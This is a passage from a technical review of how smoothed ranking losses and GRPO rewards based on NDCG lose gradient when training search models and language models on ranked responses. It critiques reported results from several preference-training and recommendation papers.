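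Annealing uses the smoothed metric itself to get a good start. Training begins with a low steepness α and raises it in stages, each starting from the weights the previous one produced. Suppose a worse document outscores a better one by 3. The slope of the comparison is 0.045 at α = 1 but only 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ at α = 8. If the first stage reduces the lead to 0.2, the slope at α = 8 becomes 1.1, and the later stage can finish correcting the order. If the lead is still 3 after the first stage, raising α removes the little gradient there was.

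Annealing works as intended only if the scores stay on roughly the same scale, since spreading them out sharpens the metric just as raising α does. A penalty on large weights or a bounded output can keep the scale steady. A very sharp metric also follows the exact order of the training lists more closely, which can lead to overfitting. It may therefore be best to stop raising α before the approximation is nearly exact.

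An improvement from annealing would not prove that vanishing gradients were the problem. Low sharpness also smooths away local optima, so the model might do better because it avoided a poor one. To tell which explanation is right, researchers would have to check whether the pairs that annealing corrects are the ones that had almost no gradient at high sharpness.

### Explanation ranking in 2026

Bailleux, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) made a more recent comparison in *Explanation Quality Assessment as Ranking with Listwise Rewards*. They trained models to rank five explanations of how two sentences are related, for example why one follows from the other. A person wrote one explanation in each list, and the other four came from templates of decreasing quality. The trained model then served as a reward model for a language model. The table shows NDCG@5 on validation data during training with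 DeBERTa-v3, a text encoder with 184 million parameters.

| Epoch | ApproxNDCG | RankNet | ListNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.701 | 0.678 | 0.712 |
| 10 | 0.818 | 0.801 | 0.834 |
| 20 | 0.860 | 0.843 | 0.891 |
| 30 | 0.873 | 0.855 | 0.910 |
| 50 | 0.874 | 0.856 | 0.911 |

ApproxNDCG levels off at 0.874 with some lists still in the wrong order. RankNet levels off at the same stage and at a lower value, although its loss keeps a gradient on every wrongly ordered pair, so the ApproxNDCG plateau is not enough to show that its gradient vanished. A learning curve can also flatten because the model has reached the limit of what it can learn from the features or labels. The labels here include a random component, so no model could predict every order.

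ListNet also had an advantage unrelated to gradients on wrong pairs. It learns the spacing of the labels as well as their order, because its loss is lowest when the differences between scores equal the differences between labels. Bailleux and colleagues value this spacing because a reward model that gives similar scores to good and bad explanations provides a weak training signal. They measured it by dividing the standard deviation of the scores by that of the labels, which gave 0.85 for ListNet, 0.52 for ApproxNDCG and 0.34 for RankNet.

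Some of the published figures are hard to reconcile. With ApproxNDCG, the encoders DeBERTa-v3 and RoBERTa have the same NDCG@5, rank correlation and spread to three decimals, and the same is true with RankNet. Two separately trained models would be very unlikely to agree this closely. RoBERTa with ListNet also has an NDCG@5 of 0.996 in one table and 0.891 in another.

The range of the published scores can't be used to calculate how saturated ApproxNDCG was either, because the paper does not give the steepness or the scale of the scores used in the loss. For RankNet, the published range is 0.43. Even if every pair were in the right order by that much, the logistic loss would be 0.50 per pair, yet the reported training loss is 0.11. Either the published scores are on a different scale from those used in the loss, or one of the figures is wrong. The study is better evidence that learning curves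 can look alike under very different losses than it is for any ranking of the losses.

### From a lower score to a vanished gradient

To show that a vanishing gradient lowered a model's score, researchers would have to establish that training produces pairs that are in the wrong order by a wide margin, that those pairs receive much less gradient than others, and that the score improves when they restore the missing gradient and change nothing else.

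The three-image example demonstrates the loss of gradient, but only in a constructed list. Restoring the gradient improved results both in the experiment with the slope of the straight line and in Yu's experiments with repaired gradients. Yu's improvement was at most 0.010 in NDCG, and the network design may have contributed to it. The benchmark tables don't show how many pairs were badly misordered during training or how much gradient those pairs received.

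The neural-network comparisons from 2020 onwards used Adam and its close relatives. With these optimisers, the distribution of the gradient among pairs matters more than its total size. Measuring only the total would not be enough, because a model could have a large total gradient that comes almost entirely from near-ties, as in the three-image case.

Recording the distribution would take little extra computation, because the slope of each comparison depends only on the steepness and the two scores, which the software computes anyway. At regular intervals, researchers could count the wrongly ordered pairs and how many of them have a slope below, say, 1% of the peak. Repeating this at several levels of steepness, with the same network, starting weights and score scale, would show whether the number of these saturated pairs rises as the final NDCG falls. If NDCG fell without such a rise, researchers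 would have to look for another cause, such as gradients that point in the wrong direction or a poor local optimum.

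## Training experiments on language models with ranked responses

Search models are trained and tested on the same thing, the order of a list. Researchers who train a language model on ranked responses usually judge it by the text it writes, so any harm from a vanished gradient affects the result indirectly. The model could write better answers while still putting many lists in the wrong order, or learn every order without its answers improving.

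Liu and colleagues started this line of work in 2024 with LiPO, which treats preference training as ranking a list of responses, with a pair as a list of two. Any ranking loss can then replace the DPO loss. Their preferred version, LiPO-λ, applies LambdaRank's weights to the DPO score. In the 2025 conference version of the paper, they report that LiPO-λ beat variants of DPO and SLiC, a hinge-loss method, by a clear margin on several tasks. LiPO-λ keeps the logistic gradient on wrongly ordered pairs, so its results provide little evidence about the harm that flat regions do. Measuring that harm requires training on a smoothed metric.

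### Nine objectives on the same lists

Zhao and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, on about 60,000 prompts with eight responses each. The responses came from UltraFeedback, a public collection of rated answers, and from a fine-tuned Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters. The reward model ArmoRM supplied the labels. The two main models they trained were Qwen2-0.5B and Mistral-7B, which have 0.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. Their method, Permutative Preference Alignment, applies NeuralNDCG to the DPO score.

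Each trained model answered 1,968 held-out prompts. Two reward models, ArmoRM itself and a separate model that compares two responses at a time, judged its answers against those of the same model before preference training. GPT-4 Turbo judged answers to the 805 questions of AlpacaEval, a public benchmark. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that the trained model won.

| Objective | Qwen2: separate judge | Qwen2: ArmoRM | Qwen2: AlpacaEval | Mistral: separate judge | Mistral: ArmoRM | Mistral: AlpacaEval |
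|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, best against worst | 60.75 | 56.86 | 57.95 | 71.90 | 70.66 | 74.75 |
| DPO, best against each other response | 60.32 | 58.33 | 58.74 | 84.43 | 82.37 | 86.69 |
| DPO, all pairs | 63.82 | 60.54 | 57.23 | 85.34 | 83.31 | 82.79 |
| RankNet | 62.27 | 59.04 | 58.94 | 85.61 | 84.22 | 86.94 |
| SLiC (hinge) | 63.31 | 60.70 | 61.00 | 84.12 | 83.46 | 83.27 |
| LambdaRank | 62.30 | 59.04 | 58.72 | 85.11 | 82.52 | 86.13 |
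| ListMLE | 63.03 | 59.76 | 57.05 | 83.79 | 83.61 | 83.46 |
| ApproxNDCG | 61.46 | 58.59 | 58.16 | 82.04 | 74.64 | 85.80 |
| NeuralNDCG | 64.25 | 61.36 | 61.64 | 84.98 | 83.05 | 87.54 |

NeuralNDCG has the highest win rates on the small model, but its lead over all-pairs DPO with the separate judge is only 0.43 points, which is eight or nine of the 1,968 prompts. On Mistral, it is slightly behind all-pairs DPO, RankNet and LambdaRank with that judge, but ranks first on AlpacaEval. RankNet has the best average over the three Mistral measures, 85.6 against 85.2 for NeuralNDCG, but Zhao and colleagues leave RankNet out of their summary table for that model.

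The training details list a single random seed, and the paper reports no spread between runs. Two of the published results give some indication of the noise. With two responses per prompt, ListMLE and the pairwise logistic loss are the same function, yet their win rates on the small model were 60.14 and 60.75, a、difference larger than NeuralNDCG's lead. The gap between RankNet and all-pairs DPO is more worrying. RankNet normally uses the same logistic loss over all pairs, but the two rows differ by 1.6 points on the small model and by 4.2 points on AlpacaEval with Mistral. Either the two implementations differ in a way the paper doesn't describe, or repeated runs vary by more than most of the differences in the table.

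ApproxNDCG does worse than NeuralNDCG on all six measures. Zhao and colleagues also used MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions, and give ApproxNDCG an average of 59.33 over the four measures on the small model. The four published scores actually average 58.54, which puts it sixth of nine instead of third. (MT-Bench is too small to separate the methods, since a win rate based on 80 questions has a standard error of roughly 5 points.)

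ApproxNDCG's largest deficit is on Mistral with ArmoRM as the judge, where it trails NeuralNDCG by 8.4 points. The standard error of that difference is about 1.3 points, so the choice of test prompts can't explain it. ArmoRM also supplied the training labels, so this measure is the closest to what the model was learning. If some lists had lost their gradient, one would expect a deficit here. On AlpacaEval, however, ApproxNDCG is ahead of all-pairs DPO, SLiC and ListMLE. The model trained with ApproxNDCG also wrote the longest answers there, 55% longer than the starting model's. GPT-4 judges can favour long answers, and Zhao and colleagues do not report a win rate corrected for length.

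Two further tests favour NeuralNDCG, but neither includes ApproxNDCG. On Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, NeuralNDCG led four other methods by 0.5 to 1.4 points on three measures, while all-pairs DPO led on the fourth, the Arena-Hard benchmark. In the second test, twenty human raters compared 300 pairs of answers and preferred NeuralNDCG's to the starting model's in 68% of cases, to DPO's in 55% and to LiPO's in 54%. If each match-up had 100 pairs, the standard error is about 5 points, so the raters may have had no preference for NeuralNDCG over DPO or LiPO.

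### The sharpness sweep

Zhao and colleagues trained the small model with NeuralNDCG at several temperatures and found that the win rate tended to fall as the smoothed metric came closer to true NDCG. One explanation they offer is that a closer approximation has more plateaus, where the gradient vanishes and training stops. The other is that many lists contain several good responses with similar labels, and forcing these responses apart can make some of them less probable.

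The paper plots gradients for one constructed list of five items with evenly spaced labels, moving one score and holding the other four fixed. The slopes are smooth at high temperatures and spiky at low ones, as expected from the calculus. Gradients were not measured during training. The gradient a real list receives depends on how far apart its scores are, and the paper does not report those gaps for the trained models.

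The results for different values of β extend the sweep. NeuralNDCG depends on β and τ only through β/τ, so raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 at τ = 1 has the same effect as lowering τ to 0.2 at β = 0.1. For ApproxNDCG, the product αβ sets the sharpness. The table shows win rates for the small model with the separate judge, at τ = 1 and α = 25.

| Objective | β = 0.01 | β = 0.05 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
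| NeuralNDCG | 59.58 | 63.92 | 64.25 | 58.41 |
| ApproxNDCG | 55.56 | 58.66 | 61.46 | 58.71 |
| DPO, all pairs | 61.18 | 62.12 | 63.82 | 56.12 |
| LambdaRank | 54.52 | 60.77 | 62.30 | 57.72 |
| SLiC (hinge) | 59.30 | 63.31 | 62.68 | 55.23 |
| ListMLE | 57.49 | 61.81 | 63.03 | 56.05 |

Both smoothed metrics do best at an intermediate sharpness. ApproxNDCG drops further to 56.61 at β = 1, and it does even worse at β = 0.01. Saturation can hardly explain the result at β = 0.01, because a comparison's slope there stays above 1% of its peak until the log-ratio gap exceeds about 24.

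The drop in win rate at the sharpest settings fits the plateau explanation, but the rest of the table suggests that a high β lowers win rates even without flat regions for wrongly ordered pairs. All-pairs DPO keeps its gradient on every such pair, yet it loses 7.7 points when β goes from 0.1 to 0.5, while ApproxNDCG loses only 2.8.

A likely cause is that the loss flattens out for correctly ordered pairs. With β at 0.5, the logistic gradient on such a pair falls to 0.047 once the better response leads by a log-ratio of 6. With β at 0.1, the lead has to reach 30 before the gradient falls that far. Training may therefore change the model less at a high β, and a model that has hardly changed will win only about half of its comparisons with its earlier self. The smoothed metrics also level off for correctly ordered pairs, so the same effect could explain part of their decline.

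The sweep can't separate the two explanations that Zhao and colleagues give, because both follow from the same spike in the gradient. Suppose one pair has nearly tied scores and labels only 0.02 apart, while another is in the wrong order by a log-ratio gap of 4 and has labels 0.4 apart. At the main ApproxNDCG settings, the comparison slope is about 5,500 times larger for the nearly tied pair. If each slope is weighted by the difference in labels and the discount is ignored, that pair's gradient is still about 275 times larger. Raising the sharpness therefore shrinks the gradient for the pair that needs correcting and also concentrates training on separating two responses of almost equal quality.

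The runs with two responses per prompt come closest to testing whether the main problem is that training forces similarly good responses apart. In these runs, Zhao and colleagues kept only the best and worst responses, so there were no similarly good ones to separate. If forced separation were the main problem, lower sharpness should help more with lists of eight than with lists of two. With ApproxNDCG, halving β from 0.1 to 0.05 did the opposite, raising the win rate by 1.8 points for lists of two and lowering it by 2.8 for lists of eight. With NeuralNDCG, the same change lowered the win rate by 3.3 points for lists of two and by only 0.3 for lists of eight, which is consistent with forced separation. These are single runs with differences of a few points, so they don't settle the matter.

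A better design would hold the sharpness constant and change one thing at a time. Giving nearly equal responses the same label would remove the forced separation. Replacing the logistic curve with one whose tail decays more slowly would restore some gradient to badly misordered pairs.

### A reversed remark about α

In an appendix, Zhao and colleagues say that ApproxNDCG becomes less accurate as α increases, but their own formula implies the opposite. In their example list of five items, with scores of 1.0, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, the top item has a true rank of 1. The formula gives it a soft rank of 2.5 at α = 1 and 1.01 at α = 25, so accuracy rises with α, as Qin and colleagues proved in general. Zhao and colleagues make the same reversal when they discuss gradients, attributing spiky gradients to low α.

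This may be only a slip in reading the plots. It would matter more if the code divided by α instead of multiplying by it. With α = 25 and β = 0.1, a pair in the wrong order by a log-ratio gap of 10 would then keep more than 99.9% of the peak slope, so saturation could not explain ApproxNDCG's poor results. The published derivation multiplies by both α and β, which supports the simpler explanation of a slip.

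### When the gradient points the wrong way

One of the changes that Zhao and colleagues made to NeuralNDCG was to rescale NeuralSort's weights. When they left out the rescaling, the small model's win rate with the separate judge dropped from 64.25 to 57.32, a larger difference than any change in the choice of loss made. They suggest that without rescaling, some responses contribute too much to the metric.

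Without rescaling, the metric can fall as a good response moves ahead of the others. Suppose that a list has three responses, only one of which has any gain, and that τ = 1. The unscaled metric is 0.710 when all three scores are tied, 0.688 when the good response leads by 0.1, and 0.649 when it leads by 0.5. It doesn't return to 0.710 until the lead reaches about 1.2, which is a log-ratio lead of about 12 when β is 0.1. The metric falls because NeuralSort subtracts each item's total distance from the other scores, so an item whose score differs from the others loses weight in every position. Close to a tie, a gradient step therefore moves the good response's score back towards the others. With rescaling, the metric rises as soon as the good response moves ahead.

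DPO scores start tied, so a model trained without the rescaling is in this region for its early steps. The gradient there is far from zero but has the wrong sign. In Yu's search experiments, correcting the gradient's direction also produced larger gains than restoring its size, at least for precision and average precision.

The other changes had smaller effects. Training on only the top four positions of an eight-response list lowered the win rate by 2.3 points, in line with the losses from truncation in search. Using the label itself as the gain lowered it by 0.8 points, and using other discounts lowered it by 1.1 to 1.8 points. Some of these differences are no larger than the noise between runs.

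### DRPO and the slow-tailed curve

Zhou and colleagues trained with a curve whose slope shrinks much more slowly. Their method, Direct Ranking Preference Optimization (DRPO), uses diffNDCG and replaces the DPO score with a new per-token score. They later retitled the paper *Holistic Utility Preference Learning*.

The main experiments used a public dataset of helpful and harmless conversations from Anthropic. Each prompt came with a preferred and a rejected response, and the team added six more from a fine-tuned Qwen1.5 model with 4 billion parameters. A reward model built on DeBERTa scored all eight. The team then trained versions of Qwen1.5 with 0.5 and 1.8 billion parameters and compared their answers with the dataset's preferred responses. GPT-4 chose the answer that was more "helpful, harmless, and concise".

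With GPT-4 as judge, DRPO won 42.8% of comparisons on the smaller model, compared with 35.6% for LiPO and 33.9% for all-pairs DPO. On the larger model, the win rates were 69.1%, 63.0% and 56.2%. DRPO uses a different score and a different loss from the other methods, so its lead could come from either or both. The ablation on the smaller model separates their effects.

| Objective | Score | GPT-4, against preferred response | Reward model, against preferred response | Reward model, against starting model |
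|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, all pairs | DPO | 33.9 ± 1.0 | 45.7 ± 2.7 | 69.7 ± 4.5 |
| LiPO | DPO | 35.6 ± 4.3 | 53.7 ± 2.5 | 79.1 ± 3.0 |
| diffNDCG | DPO | 38.3 ± 3.4 | 53.9 ± 1.5 | 73.4 ± 3.2 |
| diffNDCG (DRPO) | New | 42.8 ± 5.0 | 58.4 ± 2.9 | 79.9 ± 3.9 |

With the same DPO score, diffNDCG does better than all-pairs DPO but not clearly better than LiPO. It is 2.7 points ahead of LiPO with GPT-4 as the judge, level on one reward-model measure and 5.7 points behind on the other. It leads LiPO on all three measures only with the new score.

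Zhou and colleagues do not say whether the spreads cover separate training runs or only separate samples of test prompts. Nearly all the reward-model win rates are multiples of 1/512, which suggests 512 comparisons for each figure. If so, sampling error alone would be about 2 points. Tuning is a larger concern, because β was fixed at 0.1 for DPO and LiPO in these experiments. When Zhao and colleagues varied β on different data, the result for all-pairs DPO changed by 7.7 points, slightly more than DRPO's lead over LiPO on the smaller model with GPT-4 as judge.

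It is also unclear from the results whether the slow tail helps. Zhou and colleagues never compare it with a logistic curve inside the same loss, and they do not list the steepness α among their default settings. Without α and the spread of the scores, we cannot tell how many wrongly ordered pairs were in the tail. Replacing diffNDCG with a loss that uses the same soft sort but penalises every misplaced position equally lowered the GPT-4 win rate from 42.8% to 33.1%. Both losses use the slow-tailed curve, so this difference comes from how they weight the positions.

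On Mistral-7B, with four responses per prompt, DRPO's lead over LiPO shrank to 1.2 points on a length-controlled version of AlpacaEval (26.5% against 25.3%). DRPO scored 7.3 on MT-Bench, the same as DPO and 0.1 below LiPO. The results were more consistent on Qwen-VL-Chat, a model that handles images as well as text. There, DRPO beat LiPO on all three benchmarks, including by 1.4 points on MM-Vet and 1.6 on MM-Bench.

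### A margin that grows with rank

The new score is also designed so that the right order alone is not enough. With the default setting of β = 1, which has a different role here from β in the DPO score, it is

score = average log probability per token + m · q − V(q),

where q is the response's rank by label, starting from 0 for the best, m is a positive constant, and V(q) is a running average of the log probabilities of past responses with the same labelled rank. Since q is larger for worse responses, the middle term gives them a head start. A better response counts as ahead only if

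(its log probability − its running average) − (the worse response's log probability − its running average) > m × (difference in rank).

If m were 0.01, the best of eight responses would need to lead the worst by 0.07 per token on this measure. For responses of 200 tokens each, that is a lead of 14 in log probability, compared with 2 for neighbours in the ranking. Zhou and colleagues chose a margin that grows with the difference in rank because neighbouring responses tend to be similar in quality, while distant ones should be clearly separated.

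The running average changes the target during training. If the model has learned to give better responses higher probabilities and V(q) has adjusted to match, the log probability and the running average cancel for a typical response. This leaves a score of m · q, which is highest for the worst response. The objective again treats the list as wrongly ordered, and training keeps pushing the responses apart. The average changes slowly, keeping 99.99% of its old value at each update, but it still prevents the model from staying permanently in the flat region for correctly ordered lists.

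This is a stronger version of the fixed lead that Rolínek and colleagues used in image-retrieval training. It also makes the shape of the tail more important, because a margin makes some correctly ordered pairs count as wrong, and a logistic curve would give almost no gradient to the pairs that fall furthest short of the margin.

### What the new score did for PiRank

Zhou and colleagues also used their score in other methods. The most striking change was in PiRank, a smoothed version of NDCG built on NeuralSort. With the new score, PiRank's GPT-4 win rate rose from 26.1% to 42.4% on the smaller model, almost level with DRPO, and from 50.7% to 66.6% on the larger model.

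It would be easy to credit the margin for this, but the new score differs from the DPO score in several other ways:

- It uses the probability under the trained model alone, without dividing by the probability under a reference model.
- It divides the log probability by the number of tokens, so long responses no longer produce larger changes in score.
- It subtracts a running average for each labelled rank.
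- It puts the scores on a different scale, which changes the sharpness of any smoothed metric that uses them.

The scores also no longer start at a tie, which may matter a great deal for PiRank. Zhou and colleagues note that sorting methods of its kind can overestimate gains because their weights do not form a proper permutation, a defect that NeuralNDCG corrects by rescaling. If PiRank's gradient also points the wrong way near a tie, starting the scores elsewhere would help it avoid this problem. That would fit the much smaller gains of other methods on the same model. Fast Soft Sort, which smooths the sorting operation differently, and DPO with two responses per prompt each improved by 3.1 points.

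No experiment adds the margin on its own, so how much it contributes to the improvement is unknown. A direct test would keep the DPO score and add only m · q. If the win rate rose with m, and the gain came from lists the model had already ordered correctly, flatness on the correct side would be the likely cause of the lower win rate without the margin.

### Weighting pairs by their effect on NDCG

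LiPO keeps the pairwise loss and weights each pair by its effect on NDCG. Later comparisons of this method with all-pairs DPO have had mixed results. Zhou and colleagues found LiPO's method better on every measure at both sizes of Qwen1.5. Zhao and colleagues found it worse on the small model with both reward models as judges. On Mistral, they found that the two methods scored about the same with those judges, but LiPO's did better on AlpacaEval and MT-Bench. The two studies used different data, labels and values of β, so the advantage may depend on the setting.

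*ResLPO* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for ranking product reviews, also known as RLPO. The method first fine-tunes Mistral-7B to score each review separately, then freezes it and trains a small network to adjust the scores using the whole list. The NDCG weights apply only to this second stage. Jiang and colleagues report higher NDCG than with earlier methods, but they don't use the ranking to train the language model to write text, so the study is closer to the search experiments than to preference training.

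Lee and colleagues trained the language model itself. They took 3,000 examples from UltraFeedback, translated them into Chinese, Indonesian, Korean, Swahili and Bengali with a GPT-5 model, and built lists of four from the good and bad responses in each language and in English. In their main runs, they weighted the pairs as in NDCG-Loss2. They trained Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and compared each with a version trained only on example answers.

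With GPT-5 as the judge and a correction for length, the new method had the highest win rate in 14 of the 15 combinations of model and language. Its gains over ordinary DPO varied widely. For Llama 3, the win rate rose from 60.2% to 62.5% in Chinese, from 46.2% to 61.8% in Swahili and from 34.8% to 53.9% in Bengali. These gains can't all be credited to the NDCG weights, because the new method also ranked answers in the prompt's own language against English ones, while the DPO baseline compared responses only within one language.

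A second experiment isolates the effect of the weights better. Lee and colleagues kept the lists of four but gave every pair the same weight, and the win rate dropped noticeably. They attribute the drop to a bias towards English, which made models answer in the wrong language more often. LambdaRank's weights, those of NDCG-Loss2 and a mixture of the two all did better than equal weights. All four versions have a gradient on every wrongly ordered pair, so the improvement comes from how the pairs are weighted relative to each other.

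The full loss also includes a separate term that directly raises the probability of the best response, and that term keeps its gradient whatever the order of the list. Changing the pair weights changes the total size of the ranking loss relative to this term, so equal weights might have done worse partly because they changed this ratio. Training with equal weights and a rescaled ranking loss could test this.

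## Reinforcement learning runs that use a ranking metric as the reward

Reinforcement learning can use NDCG without smoothing it, because it needs only the metric's value. The model samples an answer, a program computes the NDCG of the resulting ranking, and training makes answers with higher rewards more likely. Since 2025, researchers have trained language models this way to sort search results and recommend products. The gradient can still vanish if all the answers sampled for a prompt earn the same reward, which is a different cause from the one in training on fixed lists.

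### How sampling produces a slope

Let R(y) be the reward for answer y, and p(y | x) the probability that the model gives this answer to prompt x. The expected reward is J = Σ p(y | x) · R(y), summed over all possible answers, and its gradient is

∇J = Σ R(y) · ∇p(y | x) = Σ p(y | x) · R(y) · ∇log p(y | x).

The first step treats the reward for a given answer as a fixed number, and the second uses ∇log p = ∇p / p. The last sum, called the *policy gradient*, is the average of R(y) · ∇log p(y | x) over answers drawn from the model, so a few samples are enough to estimate it. It contains no derivative of R, so the jumps in NDCG are not a problem.

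Subtracting a constant b from every reward leaves the average of the gradient estimate unchanged, because the average of ∇log p is Σ ∇p = ∇1 = 0. A well-chosen b makes the estimate less noisy.

Suppose a model writes the order of the four example responses as text. It writes A, B, C, D, which has an NDCG of 1, with probability p, and otherwise writes B, A, C, D, which has an NDCG of 0.843. Its expected NDCG is 0.843 + 0.157p. If p = σ(θ), the slope with respect to θ is 0.157 · p(1 − p). The slope is 0.039 when p is 0.5 but only 0.0016 when p is 0.01, so a model that nearly always writes the wrong order gets almost no gradient from the expected reward. Expected NDCG follows the same S-curve as the smoothed metrics, with θ in place of the score gap.

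### Comparing samples for the same prompt

Most of the recent work uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the algorithm behind DeepSeek's reasoning model R1. For each prompt, GRPO samples a group of answers and gives each an *advantage*:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

The advantage replaces R in the policy gradient. Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026), in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*, derive a version without the division. In that version the group mean serves as b, so there is no need to train a second network to predict the reward.

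If four samples have NDCG of 1, 1, 1 and 0.843, the mean is 0.961 and the standard deviation is 0.068, so the advantages are 0.58 for each perfect answer and −1.73 for the other. The advantages are the same if the fourth answer falls short of 1 by any amount d, because the deviations from the mean are d/4 and −3d/4, the standard deviation is d√3/4, and d cancels. Swapping C and D, which lowers NDCG by 0.007, therefore brings the same penalty as reversing the whole list, which lowers it by 0.452. Without division by the standard deviation, the penalties would be −0.006 and −0.339, so worse rankings would still receive larger penalties.

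If four samples all have an NDCG of 1, their standard deviation is zero and the advantage formula becomes 0/0. Standard implementations then set every advantage to zero, as *SCOPE-RL* (2026) notes, and the group contributes nothing to the policy gradient. This matters little when the order is correct, but four samples that all reverse the list, each with an NDCG of 0.548, also get advantages of zero. Some versions of GRPO add a penalty for drifting from a reference model, and in such groups only this penalty still changes the parameters.

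Groups with equal rewards become common as the model improves. If the model puts the right document first 95% of the time, all 16 samples do so in 44% of groups. At 99%, they all do so in 85% of groups.

Lists with several label grades allow many values of NDCG, so exact ties are less likely. Recommendation datasets often have a single target item, and NDCG@10 then takes only eleven values, one for each of the top ten ranks and zero for everything below. *Personal-Agent Mediated Recommendation with Cross-Platform User History* (2026) splits this reward into a weighted sum of yes-or-no outcomes, one for each cutoff k, that record whether the target is in the top k. Each weight is the discount lost in falling from rank k to k + 1. Moving the target from rank 8 to rank 3 changes the outcomes at cutoffs 3 to 7 and raises NDCG by 0.185. If a share p of G samples succeeds at a given cutoff, the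 positive advantages at that cutoff add up to G · p(1 − p) before any division. This sum is zero when all or none of the samples succeed, so a group can carry a signal at one cutoff and none at another.

GRPO also gives every token in an answer the same advantage. In the example, the sample that swaps A and B receives −1.73 even on the tokens that correctly put C above D. *Rank-GRPO* (2025) rewards each position of a recommended list separately, so an item gets no credit for the items above it. *FlexRec* (2026) measures an item's value by swapping it with items the model has not yet placed, which worked better than using the item's own contribution to NDCG. These designs give the model more information about which part of a list was wrong, but a position where every sample receives the same reward still has no gradient.

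### When rewards vary little under the model

Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved a general result about this kind of flatness. For a single prompt, the length of the gradient of the expected reward is at most

6 · L · γ · (standard deviation of the reward)^(2/3),

where L is the number of tokens in the answer and γ measures how strongly the network's raw outputs respond to its parameters. The standard deviation covers all the answers the model might give, weighted by their probability. If it falls by a factor of 1,000, the bound falls by a factor of 100. The average reward doesn't appear in the bound, so the gradient can vanish on a prompt that the model answers badly.

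The theorem covers plain reward maximisation and, at the start of each round of updates, the older algorithm PPO. GRPO behaves differently because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. In the two-order example, the standard deviation is 0.157 · √(p(1 − p)), which can be small because the two orders have nearly the same NDCG or because one of them is rare. Dividing by it removes the effect of a small NDCG difference but only partly offsets the effect of a rare order. At p = 0.01, the undivided slope is 4% of its value at p = 0.5, and dividing by the true standard deviation raises this to 20%. At the same p, a real group of 16 samples would contain both orders only about 15% of the time.

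To see how common such prompts are, Razin and colleagues measured rewards on seven text-generation datasets with the small models GPT-2 and T5-base. Three of the datasets had many prompts with a low average reward and almost no spread. On two of these, NarrativeQA and ToTTo, the spread before training correlated with how much reinforcement learning changed a prompt's reward, at 0.48 and 0.46. For supervised training on example answers, the correlations were 0.05 and 0.16.

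Razin and colleagues showed that a low spread doesn't just mean the model never sampled a good answer. They used classification tasks with few enough possible answers to compute the exact gradient without sampling, and pretrained the model so that, for some inputs, it gave almost no probability to the label that would later earn the reward. Reinforcement learning still failed to reach a high reward on those inputs in a reasonable time, whereas supervised training did so quickly. The supervised loss is −log p, whose slope in the two-order example is 1 − p, which is close to 1 when the right answer is improbable. The logarithm keeps the gradient from vanishing here, as it does in the pairwise logistic loss.

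On NarrativeQA, a supervised phase before reinforcement learning raised the test reward from 0.116 to 0.544, while higher learning rates, more random sampling and a bonus for varied output did not help. A short supervised phase with 1% of the labelled inputs and 40% of the usual steps still led to 96% of the training reward that a full phase gave. None of these rewards was NDCG, and the models were very small by current standards, but the theorem applies to any bounded reward.

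### Search-R3 and the claim that rank alone stalls

Gui (2025), in *Search-R3*, trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters to search documents. The model writes a short analysis of the query and then a special token, whose internal representation serves as the query's position in a space of documents. A search engine returns the nearest 100. Each training query comes with one right document and one misleading document that resembles it, and the reward is

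cosine similarity to the right document × Σ (P − 0.5 · N) / (1 + log rank),

summed over the 100 results. P is 1 at the rank of the right document, N is 1 at the rank of the misleading one, and both are 0 elsewhere. An answer without the special token gets −1.

Gui samples 16 answers per query and multiplies the rank part of the reward by a cosine similarity to keep the advantages from vanishing. As the model improves, most samples retrieve the right document first, so the rank part is 1 for all of them. Their rewards still differ because different analyses produce slightly different cosine similarities. For example, four samples at rank 1 with similarities of 0.79, 0.80, 0.80 and 0.81 have advantages of −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41.

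Gui writes that training can stall entirely without the cosine factor, but the paper supports this only with the argument above, not with a training run that leaves the factor out. It also doesn't count the groups with equal ranks. It reports that 69% of answers scored above 0.5 after training, compared with an average score of −0.39 before. All 16 samples for a query would score above 0.5 in fewer than 1% of groups if the samples were independent, and in 69% of groups if they always agreed. The published comparison between answers with and without the written analysis shows that the analysis improves retrieval, but it doesn't test the reward.

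The formula also preserves the gradient only at the top of the ranking. If neither document appears among the 100 results, the sum is zero, and so is the reward, whatever the similarity. A group in which every answer fails this way therefore still gives no gradient. The formula can also give a better answer a lower reward. Suppose the misleading document ranks first and the right one is missing, so the sum is −0.5. An answer with a similarity of 0.4 to the right document gets −0.20, and a better answer with a similarity of 0.5 gets −0.25. Adding the similarity instead of multiplying by it would avoid both problems.

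### Tests of a continuous reward term

*R²ec* (You, Li and colleagues, 2025) provides the missing ablation, using a recommender trained to reason about a customer's past purchases and then score every item in the catalogue. The researchers found NDCG insufficient as the only reward because reasoning of different quality often led to the same ranking. Their reward is therefore 95% NDCG and 5% a continuous term, the softmax probability of the item the customer chose. The table gives NDCG@10 on test data for a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model.

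| Reward | Instruments | CDs and Vinyl | Video Games |
|---|---|---|---|
| NDCG and continuous term | 0.0203 | 0.0457 | 0.0271 |
| NDCG only | 0.0208 | 0.0456 | 0.0264 |
| Continuous term only | 0.0164 | 0.0404 | 0.0254 |

Dropping the continuous term made almost no difference. The paper gives a second figure for the full model on CDs and Vinyl, 0.0472, and the difference between the two is larger than any effect of dropping the term. Training on NDCG alone did not stall, and it beat training on the continuous term alone on all three datasets.

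This result is more surprising than the continuous term's 5% weight suggests, because that weight means little in a tied group. When every sample has the same NDCG, GRPO divides the remaining differences by their own standard deviation, so the weight cancels out and the continuous term alone determines the advantages. Ties were probably frequent. On test data the chosen item reached the top 20 for only 6% to 11% of customers, so under a reward that stops at rank 20, every sample in most groups would score zero. If the training customers were similar, the continuous term supplied the only signal in most groups, and that signal was of little use. You et al. conclude that the term adds noise.

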